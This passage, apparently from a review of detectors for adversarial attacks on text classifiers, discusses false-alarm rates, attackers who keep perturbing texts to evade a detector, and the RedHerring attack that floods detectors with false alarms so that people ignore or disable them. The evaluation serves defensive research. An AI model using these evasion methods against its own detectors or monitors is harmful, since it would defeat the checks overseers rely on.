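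All these transfer tests used long texts. Tuck and Verma evaluated on IMDB, Yelp and news stories, as did *TextShield*, and neither used the one-sentence reviews in Rotten Tomatoes or SST-2. WDR and RDE both did much worse on one-sentence reviews, so the newer detectors' reported scores probably don't apply to texts that short.

### How many alarms are correct

As with the earlier detectors, precision falls when attacks are rare. If p is the share of incoming texts that are attacks, r is the detector's recall and f is its false-positive rate, then

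precision = (r × p) ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

Take a detector with a recall of 92% and a false-positive rate of 8%. Its accuracy would be 92%, about the same as that of GPS against TextFooler on IMDB. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 incoming reviews are attacks:

| | Reviews | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 92 |
| Clean | 9,900 | 792 |
| Total | 10,000 | 884 |

Only 92 of the 884 alarms, about one in ten, are correct. The false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.93%, with no loss of recall, for at least half of the alarms to be correct.

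Yoo and colleagues measured a milder version of this effect. Against the adjusted TextFooler on IMDB, RDE's F1 fell from 0.950 when attacks and clean reviews were about equally common to 0.737 when there were roughly nine clean reviews for every attack. RDE caught 98.8% of the attacks both times, but the lower F1 implies that only about 59% of its alarms were correct in the second case.

Whether such a detector is useful depends on what happens after an alarm. Deleting every flagged review would remove nearly nine honest ones for each attack. Sending the flagged reviews to a moderator would be more reasonable, because the moderator would read 884 reviews instead of 10,000 and still see 92 of the 100 attacks. TextShield's automatic repair is another option, since a false alarm then only causes the review to be classified again, often with the same label.

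### Attackers who know about the detector

A detector's score against ordinary attacks may also overstate its performance against someone trying to evade it. RDE flags texts outside the usual clusters, and many attacked texts fall there because the attack stops as soon as the label changes. Yoo and colleagues let TextFooler continue until the classifier was more than 90% confident in the wrong label. RDE's AUC on IMDB fell from 97.7% to 94.7% with BERT, and from 98.6% to 92.9% with RoBERTa.

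With RoBERTa, this raised the average number of queries from 625 to 786, and the attack had to change more words. FGWS and perplexity then detected the texts slightly better than before, which supports running different kinds of detector together. An attack that continues past the boundary might also weaken the sharpness detector and GPS, since both rely on attacked texts being unstable. Tuck and Verma did not test GPS against an attacker who adapts to it.

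An attacker may instead want the detector to raise alarms. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) tested an attack that makes a detector flag a text that the classifier still labels correctly. A moderator who keeps seeing alarms on correctly labelled texts may start ignoring the detector, or the company may switch it off.

The attack was effective against all three detectors tested. Rusert measured how often each detector correctly left a text unflagged, before and after the attack. On average, this accuracy fell by 39 percentage points for WDR, 62 for FGWS and 39 for UAPAD, a detector that adds a fixed disturbance to each text and checks whether the label changes. For FGWS on IMDB, with RoBERTa as the classifier, it fell from 92.1% to 21.6%. The classifiers' own accuracy rose slightly on average.

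Short reviews were again more vulnerable. WDR's accuracy fell by 20 points on IMDB and by 54 on Rotten Tomatoes.

Three people then saw each text with the classifier's and detector's answers and judged whether it was under attack. Their majority verdict agreed with the detector on 87% of 40 unaltered texts, 67% of 40 texts attacked by PWWS, and 41% of 40 RedHerring texts. The detector's alarms on RedHerring texts are false in the sense that the classifier was right, although a program had altered the text. The three people agreed only moderately with one another, so the percentages are rough.

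Retraining helped little. After WDR had trained on RedHerring texts from Rotten Tomatoes, its accuracy under a new attack was still below 17% with all three classifiers tested. A simpler defence, accepting an alarm only if the classifier's confidence was below about 90%, worked better. For FGWS on news stories, this raised accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, while accuracy on PWWS attacks fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. The rule works because ordinary attacks tend to leave the classifier with low confidence. It would fail against the stronger version of TextFooler that Yoo and colleagues tested, which continues until the classifier's confidence exceeds 90%.
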